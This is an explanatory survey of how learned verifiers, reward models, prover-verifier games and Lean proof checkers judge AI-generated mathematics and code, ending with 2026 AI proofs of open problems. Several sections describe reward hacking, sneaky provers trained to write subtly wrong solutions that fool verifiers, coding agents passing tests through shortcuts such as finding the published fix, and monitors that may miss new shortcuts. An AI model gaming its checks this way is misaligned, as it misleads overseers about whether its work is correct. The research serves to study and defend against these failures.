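The later verifiers do much better. MATH-VF, which needs no training of its own, uses a language model to translate a solution into a semi-formal language, then checks the steps with computer algebra and a logic solver. Its scores hardly depend on difficulty, perhaps because the software calculates equally well on easy and hard problems. The 72-billion-parameter PRM's score fell to 37.3 on the recent competition problems that Pandit and colleagues collected. So better training has helped verifiers handle harder problems, but they still fail on problems harder than those they learned from.

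Large numbers of step labels remain valuable. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) presents a training method that beats ordinary supervised training on the same data by about 9%. On ProcessBench, however, a Qwen PRM trained on large-scale step labels still scored higher overall, and a PRM trained on automatically generated pseudo-labels scored very low.

### Learning to judge one's own attempts

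A verifier can also be trained on the generator's own attempts. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a model writes eight solutions to each problem, a program labels them by comparing their answers with a reference answer, and reinforcement learning rewards the model for predicting those labels. Half the training examples are correct solutions and half are wrong, so the model can't do well by always giving the same verdict.

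This does not solve the problem of missing labels, because the labels come from known answers. Chen and colleagues also discard every problem on which all eight attempts fail, because they expect little useful signal from it. A problem with a 1% pass rate would be discarded about 92% of the time. The verifier therefore gets almost no training on such problems and has to rely on transfer from easier ones.

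The experiment does show how learning to judge relates to learning to solve. The researchers trained three sizes of Qwen2.5 either to solve problems or to judge their own solutions, then had them all judge solutions by another model:

| Model size | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

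Chen and colleagues conclude that getting better at solving doesn't make a model correspondingly better at verifying. That holds for the two smaller models, but the largest model's verification improved almost as much from learning to solve as from learning to judge.

In the other direction, models trained only to judge became about as good at solving as models trained to solve. Their average accuracies on six benchmarks were within 1.5 percentage points of each other at every size, and the largest model trained to judge used about a quarter as much text per solution as its counterpart trained to solve. This suggests that the two skills overlap a good deal in practice. Razin and colleagues showed that a model can learn to check tours without learning to find them, but with ordinary mathematical problems, a model that learns to check may partly be learning to solve. If so, its checking could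 fail on the same problems as its solving.

### DeepSeekMath-V2

The most ambitious attempt to go beyond available labels is DeepSeekMath-V2, which Shao and colleagues trained to write and check proofs. They collected 17,503 proof problems from olympiads and similar contests and had an earlier DeepSeek model write and revise proofs. Experts scored a sample of these as 0, 0.5 or 1. The researchers then trained a verifier by reinforcement learning to write a critique and predict the expert's score. If the expert's score is s and the verifier's is s′, the reward is

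1 − |s′ − s|.

This formula leaves a loophole. A verifier that gives a flawed proof a 0 receives the full reward even if the flaw it describes does not exist. The researchers therefore had experts grade critiques as well, and trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the flaws in a critique are real and justify the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade. The average grade rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the predicted scores stayed equally accurate. (The grades came from the meta-verifier itself, which the verifier had trained to satisfy, so they may overstate the improvement.)

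Next they trained a generator, with the verifier as its reward model. At first, when asked to write a proof and assess it in the same response, the generator tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore rewarded both parts. For a response in the right format, the reward is

0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × m,

where s is now the verifier's score for the proof, s′ the generator's own score for it, and m the meta-verifier's grade for the self-assessment. A worthless proof earns 0.24 if the generator accurately describes what is wrong with it, and nothing if the generator calls it perfect. A perfect proof with an accurate assessment earns 1.

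As the generator improved, its mistakes became harder to find, and experts needed more and more time to label its proofs. The researchers replaced them with an automatic procedure:

1. The verifier writes many independent critiques of a proof.
2. For each critique that reports a flaw, the meta-verifier gives several verdicts, and the critique counts as valid if most of them confirm it.
3. If enough valid critiques give the proof the lowest score that any critique gave it, that score becomes the label.
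4. If no critique reports a valid flaw, the label is 1. In unclear cases, the researchers discard the proof or send it to an expert.

The procedure is based on the idea that confirming a flaw somebody has pointed out is easier than finding it. It produced all the new labels in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues write that the labels agreed well with experts' judgments in quality checks, but they give no figure.

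For the hardest problems, the final model started with 64 proofs and 64 critiques of each, then revised the best proofs until one passed all 64 checks, for at most 16 rounds. Mathematical experts graded the highest-scoring proofs. The model fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, four of six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, and 11 of 12 from the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates. It scored 118 out of 120 on the Putnam, where the best human score was 90.

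Other results have less independent support. DeepSeek's own experts graded its proofs on IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 problems, while the scores of the other systems came from the benchmark's creators. DeepSeek's verifier graded a comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 easier problems. Grading with that verifier favours a generator trained to satisfy it. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) calls a test circular when judges from the same family supply both the training reward and the final evaluation.

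The competition results show that a verifier can guide a generator to proofs that the generator rarely writes in one attempt. Shao and colleagues also report that every fully solved problem had a proof that passed all 64 checks, and that on the other problems the generator usually identified real flaws in its own work. This is some evidence that the verifier rarely accepts flawed proofs, though there were only 24 problems. It is weaker evidence about how often the verifier rejects correct proofs, because the experts graded only the highest-scoring ones.

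*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) describes a verifier that also learned from the grades of a meta-verifier, which compared its critiques with expert judgments. The verifier accepts a proof only if eight independent checks all accept it, and it outperformed GPT-5.5 on proofs kept out of training. However, requiring all eight checks to agree rejects more correct proofs than a single check would. If each check accepted 95% of correct proofs and erred independently, all eight would accept only 66% of them.

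### Labels from a majority vote

DeepSeek's procedure still depends on experts' grades from the early rounds. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) used neither human labels nor known answers in *ScalePRM*. They had Qwen2.5-14B write eight solutions to each of 8,000 mathematics problems, and Qwen3-32B check every solution 16 times, step by step. A step counted as correct if most of the checks accepted it. For each solution, they kept one written check whose verdict on every step matched the majority's, and used these checks to train a 14-billion-parameter PRM.

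| Source of the training labels | ProcessBench score |
|---|---|
| One check per solution | 63.9 |
| One check, with the correct answer in view | 66.4 |
| Majority vote of 16 checks on each step | 67.5 |

The majority vote did slightly better than a verifier that knew the answer. Rahman and colleagues explain that a verifier that knows the answer tends to accept flawed steps when the final answer is right and reject sound steps when the final answer is wrong. They also labeled 788 steps by hand without seeing the automatic labels. The majority vote matched their labels on 89% of steps, compared with 76% for a single check.

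Voting raised the scores from 61.8 to 65.1 even when the 14-billion-parameter model did the checking itself, though the scores were lower than with a stronger model's checks. So a model can learn something from the consensus of its own checks, without a stronger model passing on its knowledge.

The researchers then used a version of the PRM that explains its verdicts to train a 7-billion-parameter generator. The generator averaged 47.4% accuracy on six benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for one rewarded for matching known answers and 34.5% before reinforcement learning. About a third of the 3.5-point lead comes from solving one more problem out of 30 on each of two AIME exams, but training without known answers still worked at least as well as training with them.

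But all these problems had known answers, which the researchers chose not to use, and the models could presumably solve many of the problems. When none of the models can solve a problem, their checks are more likely to be wrong, and voting can then make the result worse.

### When the checks share a mistake

Suppose each check has a 60% chance of detecting a certain mistake, independently of the others. A majority of 16 checks will detect it about 72% of the time. If each check's chance is only 40%, the majority's rate falls to about 14%. Voting therefore improves labels where the checks are usually right and makes them worse where the checks are usually wrong. A PRM trained on those labels would learn to accept the mistakes that most checks miss.

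DeepSeek's procedure is safer in this respect, because a few critiques can determine the label even when the rest find no flaw. If each critique independently had a 10% chance of finding a flaw, at least one of 64 would find it 99.9% of the time, and the meta-verifier would only have to confirm it. But critiques by the same model are not independent. If the verifier hasn't learned that a theorem has an exception, all 64 critiques may miss the resulting gap. The proof then receives a label of 1, which trains the next verifier to accept such gaps. A meta-verifier can't prevent this, because it only reviews flaws that a critique has reported.

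In a separate experiment, Rahman and colleagues had a generator write 16 solutions to each problem and rewarded those that reached the most common answer. For about 150 training steps, the generator improved about as fast as one rewarded for matching known answers. Then its accuracy collapsed because it had learned to give the same wrong answer every time, which earned the maximum reward. The PRM did not cause such a collapse, because it had learned from a fixed set of votes that the generator could not change.

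Consensus is an especially bad reward on problems that a generator rarely solves. If two of the 16 solutions are correct and six share the same wrong answer, training rewards those six and makes the correct answer even rarer.

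## What happens when a generator is trained against the verifier

In the measurements so far, the generators had not been trained against the verifiers that judged their solutions. In reinforcement learning, the verifier's score determines which solutions the generator learns to write more often, so a mistake about one solution affects which solutions the verifier judges later.

The danger is greatest on problems the generator rarely solves. Suppose 0.1% of a generator's solutions are correct, and the verifier accepts every correct solution and 2% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, the verifier will accept the one correct solution and about 20 wrong ones. If every accepted solution earns the same reward, about 95% of the reward goes to wrong solutions, compared with about 2% if half the generator's solutions were correct.

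Training could still help a little. If it made all 21 accepted solutions more likely by the same factor until the generator wrote nothing else, about 1 in 21 of its solutions would be correct, up from 1 in 1,000. But the verifier would then accept every solution the generator wrote, so its false positive rate on those solutions would be 100%, up from 2% before training, and its score could not guide further improvement.

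In practice, training is unlikely to favour the accepted solutions evenly. A group of 16 attempts at this problem has only a 1.6% chance of including a correct solution, but about a 28% chance of including a wrong one that the verifier accepts, so in most groups that earn any reward, only wrong solutions are rewarded. A correct solution to one hard problem may also help little with the next, whereas a style of argument that the verifier tends to accept can earn rewards on many problems.

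### Gold and proxy reward models

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the classic measurements of overoptimisation. Tracking true quality during training takes many human judgments, so the OpenAI researchers used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human judges. It compared pairs of responses to everyday instructions. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons, and then optimised a generator against each proxy. The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

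They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence, which expresses how far the probabilities of the generator's responses have moved from their original values. For best-of-N it is ln N − (N − 1)/N, or about 5.9 for 1,000 attempts and 10 for 60,000. If d is the square root of the divergence, the gain in gold score is approximately

best-of-N: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

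where α and β are constants fitted to each proxy and method. A larger β makes the gold score peak earlier. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, best-of-N works best with about 150 attempts. If β is 0.2 instead, the best number is about 1,400, so a modest improvement in the reward model allows selection from a much larger pool. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to 1,000 attempts, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

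Larger proxies gave higher gold scores. In reinforcement learning, the researchers could use the same α for every proxy and vary only β, which changed smoothly with the proxy's size. But with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons to train on, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A larger generator gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence as a smaller generator's. Penalising divergence during training, a common safeguard, had the same effect as stopping earlier, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

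For the gold score to fall, the verifier must make unusually large errors or systematically overrate some kinds of response, which a heavily optimised generator then produces more often. Ordinary random error isn't enough. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy and Karmakar, 2026) models a verifier whose scores have a correlation of ρ with true quality, where both are normally distributed. The attempt that the verifier scores highest out of N is then on average about ρ√(2 ln N) standard deviations better than a typical attempt. With a weak verifier this gain grows slowly as N increases, but it never falls.

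How much optimisation is safe depends on how much the reward model has learned. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

√min(ln M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K the divergence. Once K exceeds roughly ln M, further optimisation adds nothing and may do harm. To double the useful divergence, a developer with 10,000 comparisons would need about 100 million.

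The theory behind this formula assumes that the comparisons give no information about responses outside the dataset. A solution to an unsolved problem is always outside the dataset, so under this assumption the verifier couldn't help at all. Real reward models generalise to some extent, as the easy-to-hard experiments showed, but the formula doesn't predict how far.

Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train the generator directly on preferences.

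### Learned verifiers for programs

These experiments concern preferences between responses, with another model's opinion serving as the ground truth. Programs are a better test of reasoning verifiers because running a program shows whether it works. In Reddy and Karmakar's simplest experiment, the task is to find a short sequence of arithmetic operations that turns given inputs into given outputs. A program's true quality is the share of eight test points it gets right. For each task, they trained a deliberately shallow verifier on 1,000 labeled programs, using only which operations a program contained and how long it was as inputs.

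A single random program got about 8% of the points right. Running 2,048 programs and picking the best raised this to 83%. When the learned verifier picked instead, quality peaked at around 512 programs and fell to 10% at 2,048, although the verifier's own scores kept rising. In a larger set of possible programs, quality levelled off instead of falling, so a decline is not inevitable.

The researchers also trained a generator by reinforcement learning against a fixed learned reward model. The reward model's score rose while the true reward, measured by running the programs, fell by 90%. In a second run, they kept retraining the reward model on a 10% sample of execution results. True reward ended up six times as high as with the fixed model, which works out to about 60% of its level before the drop. Retraining on the same number of labels from a language-model judge helped less, so the benefit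 depended partly on the new labels being correct.

This is a small preprint, and Reddy and Karmakar describe their main experiments as minimal. But the comparison is relevant to unsolved problems, where no check like running the program is available. The later labels in DeepSeekMath-V2's training came mostly from the verifier's own critiques, so they are more like the judge's labels than like execution results.

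Overoptimisation doesn't require a generator that tries to deceive. Reddy and Karmakar found that picking the programs a judge scored highest, out of ordinary attempts, could produce large gaps between score and true quality. A stronger judge was significantly more robust. In a separate test, they prompted a language model to write programs that would win undeserved scores from a judge, but this failed to raise the scores.

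### Prover-verifier games

A generator rewarded for convincing a verifier may learn to write misleading solutions. Prover-verifier games use such solutions to train a stricter verifier. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues tried this at OpenAI in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), using grade-school word problems and two models from the GPT-4 family.

One model, the prover, writes the solutions. It is told to be either "helpful" and write a correct solution or "sneaky" and write a wrong one, and in both roles its goal is a solution that the verifier will accept. The verifier is about a thousandth of the prover's size, measured by compute, and stands in for a person judging the work of a more capable model.

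Ideally, the helpful prover's solutions are all correct, the verifier accepts them, and no prover of the same kind can get it to accept a wrong one. The last condition is a version of the soundness that interactive proofs require. Kirchner and colleagues prove that the game's equilibrium meets these conditions if the prover can be any function from problems to solutions, but this guarantee does not extend to real networks.

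Training proceeds in rounds, each with two stages:

1. A new verifier learns to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. The solutions come from the original prover and the provers of all earlier rounds, and half of them are correct.
2. The prover then trains in both roles against this verifier by reinforcement learning.

Both models start each round from their original state, so only the collection of solutions carries over. They also train on separate halves of the problems. The prover's reward compares the verifier's score for a solution with the average for a batch of solutions to the same problem:

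| Verifier's score | Answer suits the role | Answer doesn't suit the role |
|---|---|---|
| Above average by v | v | −v |
| Average or below | −1 | −1 |

The generator is meant to give correct answers in its helpful role and wrong answers in its sneaky role. An alternative reward, which prioritised this requirement over the verifier's score, worked less well. The helpful and sneaky solutions remained so different in style that a very small model could tell them apart. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the verifier then learned to recognise the styles instead of checking the mathematics.

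As the sneaky prover trained with the reward in the table, its mistakes became subtler. In an early solution, it added 45 and 90 minutes and got 110 instead of 135. In a later one, it had to find the cost of painting 1,150 square feet when a $50 gallon covers 400. It calculated 1,150/400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so it concluded that four gallons were needed instead of three. The rest of the solution followed correctly from that error and gave each of the two people splitting the cost a share of $100 instead of $75.

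The verifiers also became harder to fool. The researchers trained new provers solely to attack them. A verifier one hundredth the size of the prover withstood every attack from the second round on, at least for 8,000 training steps. An even smaller verifier remained vulnerable until the fifth round.

However, a verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues think a sneaky prover may more easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself. Training became unstable when the verifier was one ten-thousandth the size of the prover. The researchers didn't tune the settings for each size, so neither failure is conclusive.

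### The effect on human checkers

The researchers had 75 contractors judge the solutions, with 45 seconds for each, to find out whether people could follow them. The contractors made about 16,000 judgments, on roughly equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions. They became faster and more accurate as the helpful prover went through more rounds. By the end, they judged its solutions about as well as those of the original model, which solved fewer problems.

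A prover trained only to reach correct answers had the opposite effect. Its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible, even when the answer was right, and the contractors became slower and less accurate. Their performance fell most on problems the prover could not reliably solve, where a checker is most needed.

The sneaky solutions seemed to become harder for people to judge, too. But that result comes from a pilot study with 10 contractors, who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected it. Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed.

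The gain in legibility came with lower accuracy. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the prover from the game reached about 60% accuracy on the test problems, compared with 80% for the one trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a "legibility tax".

The game also depends on known answers, both to label the verifier's training solutions and to reward the prover. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded the prover using only the verifier's score. They continued each round until the prover's accuracy fell below 20%, then trained a new verifier on the solutions the prover had written. In later rounds the collapse generally took longer, and with some verifiers it did not happen within 8,000 steps. But each new verifier still needed labels based on known answers. On unsolved problems, the same collapse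 could happen and no one would have the labels to detect or repair it.

### Solving first and explaining afterwards

Kim and Lee try to avoid the loss of accuracy by dividing the prover's work between two models. A solver learns only to get correct answers. A translator then rewrites the solver's solution in a form that is easier to check, without changing the answer. A sneaky translator writes convincing arguments for wrong answers, and it receives the correct answer so that it can avoid it.

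The solver and translators were versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, and the verifier was a Qwen2 model with 1.5 billion. On 1,024 grade-school problems, they got these results:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so it lost almost no accuracy. But the comparison with the ordinary game may overstate the new method's advantage. Kim and Lee note that their ordinary prover had no chance to reason before writing its proof, which may partly explain its low score.

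They also ran no tests with people. They observed that the translated solutions became shorter and more structured, but it is unknown whether human checkers would judge them more accurately. This matters because about 43% of the solver's answers were wrong, and a faithful translator has to keep those too. Training penalizes the translator for making a wrong answer convincing, but applying the penalty again requires the correct answer.

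### Coding agents

*The Verification Horizon* (Alibaba's Qwen Team, 2026) argues that for coding agents, which edit and run software over many steps, checking solutions has become harder than producing them. Tests and reward models capture only part of what a user wants, and training teaches the generator to exploit what they miss. The paper concludes that no fixed reward will keep working as generators improve, so developers must improve the verifier too. This fits the earlier finding that verifiers miss more mistakes when the generator is stronger.

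The paper's best evidence comes from training a Qwen model to repair real software, with a reward for passing the project's tests. Some attempts passed through shortcuts, such as finding the published fix. The researchers therefore trained another version with a monitor that inspected the agent's actions and reduced the reward for suspicious ones. They updated its list of suspicious behaviours as new shortcuts appeared. The table gives the share of attempts that passed the tests, and the share that did so without triggering the monitor:

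| Benchmark | Passed, trained without monitor | No shortcut flagged | Passed, trained with monitor | No shortcut flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 77.8% | 36.5% | 65.7% | 65.0% |
| SWE-Bench Multilingual | 74.5% | 50.7% | 67.2% | 66.3% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 54.0% | 33.4% | 50.4% | 50.3% |

The model trained without the monitor looks better on every benchmark when only test results count, but it is clearly worse once flagged attempts count as failures. However, the same kind of monitor was used both to flag these attempts and to train the other model. That model may partly have learned shortcuts the monitor doesn't recognise, so the true improvement could be smaller than it appears in the table.

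The Qwen Team also found that tasks an earlier model never solved were much more likely to have unclear instructions or tests that didn't match the instructions. On such tasks, a low pass rate doesn't mean the problem is hard, and passing the tests may require doing something other than what was asked.

For larger projects, where an agent writes a whole program from a description, the researchers used language models as evaluators to pick the best of up to four versions of each program. A choice was correct if that version did best on the original project's tests. Claude Opus 4.7 chose correctly 70% of the time and DeepSeek V4 Pro 55%. Evaluators sometimes fixed a program's bugs before judging it, much as small models had filled gaps in flawed proofs and then accepted them.

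Even an imperfect evaluator helped somewhat in choosing training examples. A model scored 23.5 when trained on about 9,100 programs that an evaluator had rated highly, and 21.6 when trained on the same number of random programs. Training on all 19,050 programs without an evaluator raised the score to 24.8 but took more computation.

These results show that tests and language models often misjudge code, and that training can make this worse. They don't show that checking is harder than solving, because the experiments don't compare the difficulty of the two on the same tasks. Much of the trouble comes from instructions that leave open what the user wants, whereas a mathematical conjecture states exactly what a proof must establish.

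The paper also cites Rice's theorem, by which no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial property of behaviour. A verifier can still prove that a particular program is correct. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) describes training with a program verifier, which checks code against a formal specification. The share of tasks solved on DafnyBench, a benchmark for verified code, rose from 66.1% to 93.5%. Even so, the reward included an integrity audit that could overrule the verifier, presumably because a proof shows only that the code meets its specification, and the specification may be flawed.

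## AI proofs of open problems in 2026

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and a mathematician at Anthropic released AI-generated proofs for problems that had been open for decades. Nobody had a solution to compare them with, which makes them the hardest cases for a verifier. However, the releases are not experiments, because the companies chose what to release and, for most of the results, nobody yet knows whether the proof is correct.

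### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough. The manuscripts include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a well-known problem in computer science, and a claim that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8.

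Choosing results for their significance doesn't remove the wrong ones. Coverage of the release describes no procedure for removing them, so it is unclear whether OpenAI used a learned verifier as a filter. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that a company representative told Retraction Watch, a site that tracks withdrawn research, that OpenAI released about half of the results without full verification.

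OpenAI also says that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. If so, a verifier had no large pool of attempts to choose from, although the agent may have checked its own work during the roughly three hours of computing an average result took. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, advises treating the single-prompt claim as unverified until outsiders can use the model and replicate the results, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

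The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. A sign error in one invalidated an argument in that manuscript and a construction the other two relied on. The company revised 14 more, with changes ranging from repaired proofs to an updated citation. It says it found the problems in an internal audit. In mid-November the number of withdrawals was still three.

Three manuscripts are 0.4% of the release, and all 17 are 2.4%. These figures are a poor estimate of the true error rate, because they cover only what OpenAI noticed within a day, before outside mathematicians had read much of the collection. Even a complete count of errors would give only the precision of OpenAI's selection. Calculating the true positive and true negative rates would also require knowing how many correct and wrong solutions OpenAI left out.

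Formal proofs cover less than half of the collection. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's repository lists 300 of the remaining 719 headline results as formalised in Lean. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, counts 290 results with Lean code in a post on his blog Xena, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). He finds that in about 38 of these, the code does not state the manuscript's main theorem. For example, one manuscript claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only one of the manuscript's corollaries. By his count, that leaves about 250 results, or a third of the release, with Lean code that might establish the main claim.

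None of the three withdrawn manuscripts had Lean code. This is only weak evidence that formal proofs prevent such errors, because all three withdrawals trace to one mistake, and a single mistake would fall among the unformalised manuscripts more than half the time even if formalisation had no effect.

### One model's verdict on one result

The mathematician Melissa Lee tried to check one of the more prominent results with ChatGPT. The response, generated by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, was that the result was a serious hallucination that nobody should cite or submit to a journal without a full expert audit. 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026) relays this account from Lee's article in The Conversation and does not name the result.

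The model's rejection of the proof can't be scored as right or wrong until it is known whether the proof is correct. Even then, a correct rejection could be luck, and one verdict is far too few to estimate an error rate.

A reward model's rejection of a claimed proof of a famous open problem is weak evidence that the proof is wrong. If the model learned during training that the problem is unsolved, it may reject any claimed solution for that reason alone. Suppose it rejects 99% of wrong proofs of famous problems and 95% of correct ones. Someone who was 90% sure that a proof was correct before asking the model should still be about 89.6% sure after the model rejects it.

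Research problems with known solutions offer a better test of a learned grader. First Proof, a challenge organised by mathematicians, sets AI systems problems that its contributors have already solved. Even so, OpenAI wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. The organisers paid experts to grade the solutions in a later round with four AI systems. Lauren Williams of Harvard, a member of the team, told Scientific American that such grading is "kind of a painful, thankless task". A researcher with access to the solutions and grades could run a learned grader on the same solutions and calculate how often it accepts incorrect ones and rejects correct ones.

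Graders can no longer rely much on the quality of the writing to judge whether a proof is correct. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, explains in Live Science's *Proof by intimidation* that bad writing used to reveal bad mathematicians, but AI proofs look convincing whether they are right or wrong. A learned verifier that associated good writing with correctness would be misled too.

### What a formal proof checker does

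A formal proof checker checks a proof against fixed rules instead of estimating from examples whether the proof is correct. In Lean, the author writes both the theorem and the proof in a formal language. A large part of the software expands the author's shorthand into elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel checks those steps one at a time. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* compares the kernel to an auditor, who can confirm that a company's accounts balance without knowing its business.

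Lean treats a theorem as a specification and a proof as a program that meets it. Take the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even. A number is even if it equals k + k for some whole number k. The proof is then a program that takes the halves of the two numbers, k and m, and returns k + m as half of their sum, along with a derivation of

(k + k) + (m + m) = (k + m) + (k + m).

The kernel checks that every step of the derivation follows from a permitted rule. If the author had mistakenly given k + m + 1 as half of the sum, the kernel would reject any attempted derivation, because no valid one would exist.

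A learned verifier's error rates vary with the subject, the difficulty and the generator, while a proof assistant's kernel applies the same rules to every proof. When correct solutions are very rare, even a learned verifier that seldom accepts wrong ones has low precision. A kernel that works as intended never accepts an invalid proof, so its precision on formal proofs is 100%, however rare valid proofs are and however long a generator has trained against it.

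The kernel rejects any proof with a missing step, even one that a mathematician could fill in immediately. It can't check ordinary prose, so somebody has to translate the proof into formal language first. Twelve referees spent four years on Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, and would say only that they were 99% sure of it. Hales then began a project to formalize the proof, which took about 20 work-years, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026).

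AI has made translating proofs into formal languages much faster. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that it had formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, in 13 million lines of Lean. But a failed attempt to translate a proof is still only weak evidence against it, since the translator may be at fault.

The kernel is also software and can have bugs. In July 2026, a bug came to light that affected the Lean kernel's ability to reject invalid proofs, and the developers fixed it. A generator trained to pass the kernel might come across such a bug, much as it finds weaknesses in a learned verifier.

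One protection is to run a proof through several kernels written by different people in different programming languages. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another. A panel of language-model judges offers less protection, because when one judge accepts a wrong answer, most of the others often do too.

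### The Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he developed with Claude, the company's AI model. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that all zeros of the zeta function, apart from those at −2, −4, −6 and so on, have a real part of 1/2. The zeta function is closely tied to the distribution of the prime numbers.

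Alpöge published about 17 million lines of Lean and a four-page statement, but no written proof for a referee to read. He acknowledged in the statement that he was not yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his account of them "might make zero sense", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. So even he relied on Lean to establish that the proof was right.

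Eight days earlier, Buzzard had published four questions to ask whenever someone claims that Lean has checked a proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), answered all four the day after the release:

1. Is the formal statement the right one? Alpöge used the definition in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, which experts had already vetted.
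2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof.
3. Does it prove that exact statement? Two independent tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's version and confirmed that they were identical.
4. Is the proof valid? Lean's official kernel and several independent ones accepted it. For two of these there is also a mathematical proof, which takes set theory for granted, that they never accept an invalid argument.

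*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) describes many of these checks in detail. An author could make any theorem provable by adding it as an assumption, so Sutherland listed everything the proof assumes and found only Lean's three standard axioms. An independent kernel called nanoda checked the entire proof in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads. Lean's official kernel was still checking the exported proof when he last updated the page on November 20, but the communities reported the next day that the kernel had accepted it.

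Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, a tool from the company whose model helped find the proof. This connection matters little because the results came from the checking programs, and anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the checks on the published files. It would be a reason to doubt the results if a learned judge had produced them.

The statement itself is short. In ordinary notation, Mathlib's definition reads as follows:

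For every complex number s with ζ(s) = 0, if s ≠ 1 and s is not −2(n + 1) for any natural number n, then Re(s) = 1/2.

The formula has n + 1 because natural numbers start at 0 in Lean. The point s = 1 is a special case because the zeta function has no true value there. A number theorist can compare this statement with the textbook version in a minute, without reading any of the 17 million lines.

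The communities' certificate covers the classical hypothesis. Alpöge's files also contain a generalised version for the Dirichlet L-functions, a family of related functions, and this version also passed Sutherland's checks. As of early December, the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award its million-dollar prize for the problem. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician, noted that no human yet fully understood the proof.

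### When the formal statement is wrong

Buzzard uses Fermat's Last Theorem to show how even a short statement can be mistranslated into Lean. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A natural Lean version lets a, b and c be any natural numbers, which include 0. This version is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

A mistake that makes a formal statement false tends to come to light, because nobody can prove the statement. A mistake that makes the statement easier to prove is more dangerous. If someone added the condition that c is smaller than a, the equation would trivially have no solutions, and the kernel would correctly accept a short proof of a worthless theorem. If a generator writes its own formal statements and earns a reward whenever the kernel accepts its proof, training will favour mistakes that make the statements easier.

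The amount of code a person has to read to check a statement varies enormously. Buzzard's examples include the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups, and the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry:

| Theorem | What a person must read to check the statement |
|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | One line that uses definitions already in Mathlib |
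| Classification of finite simple groups | About 5,600 lines of definitions |
| Hodge conjecture | Over 10,000 lines |

The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that mathematicians had already proved on paper. Buzzard hasn't met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases on the list. He writes that the best evidence for the statement is that Axiom's code proves it.

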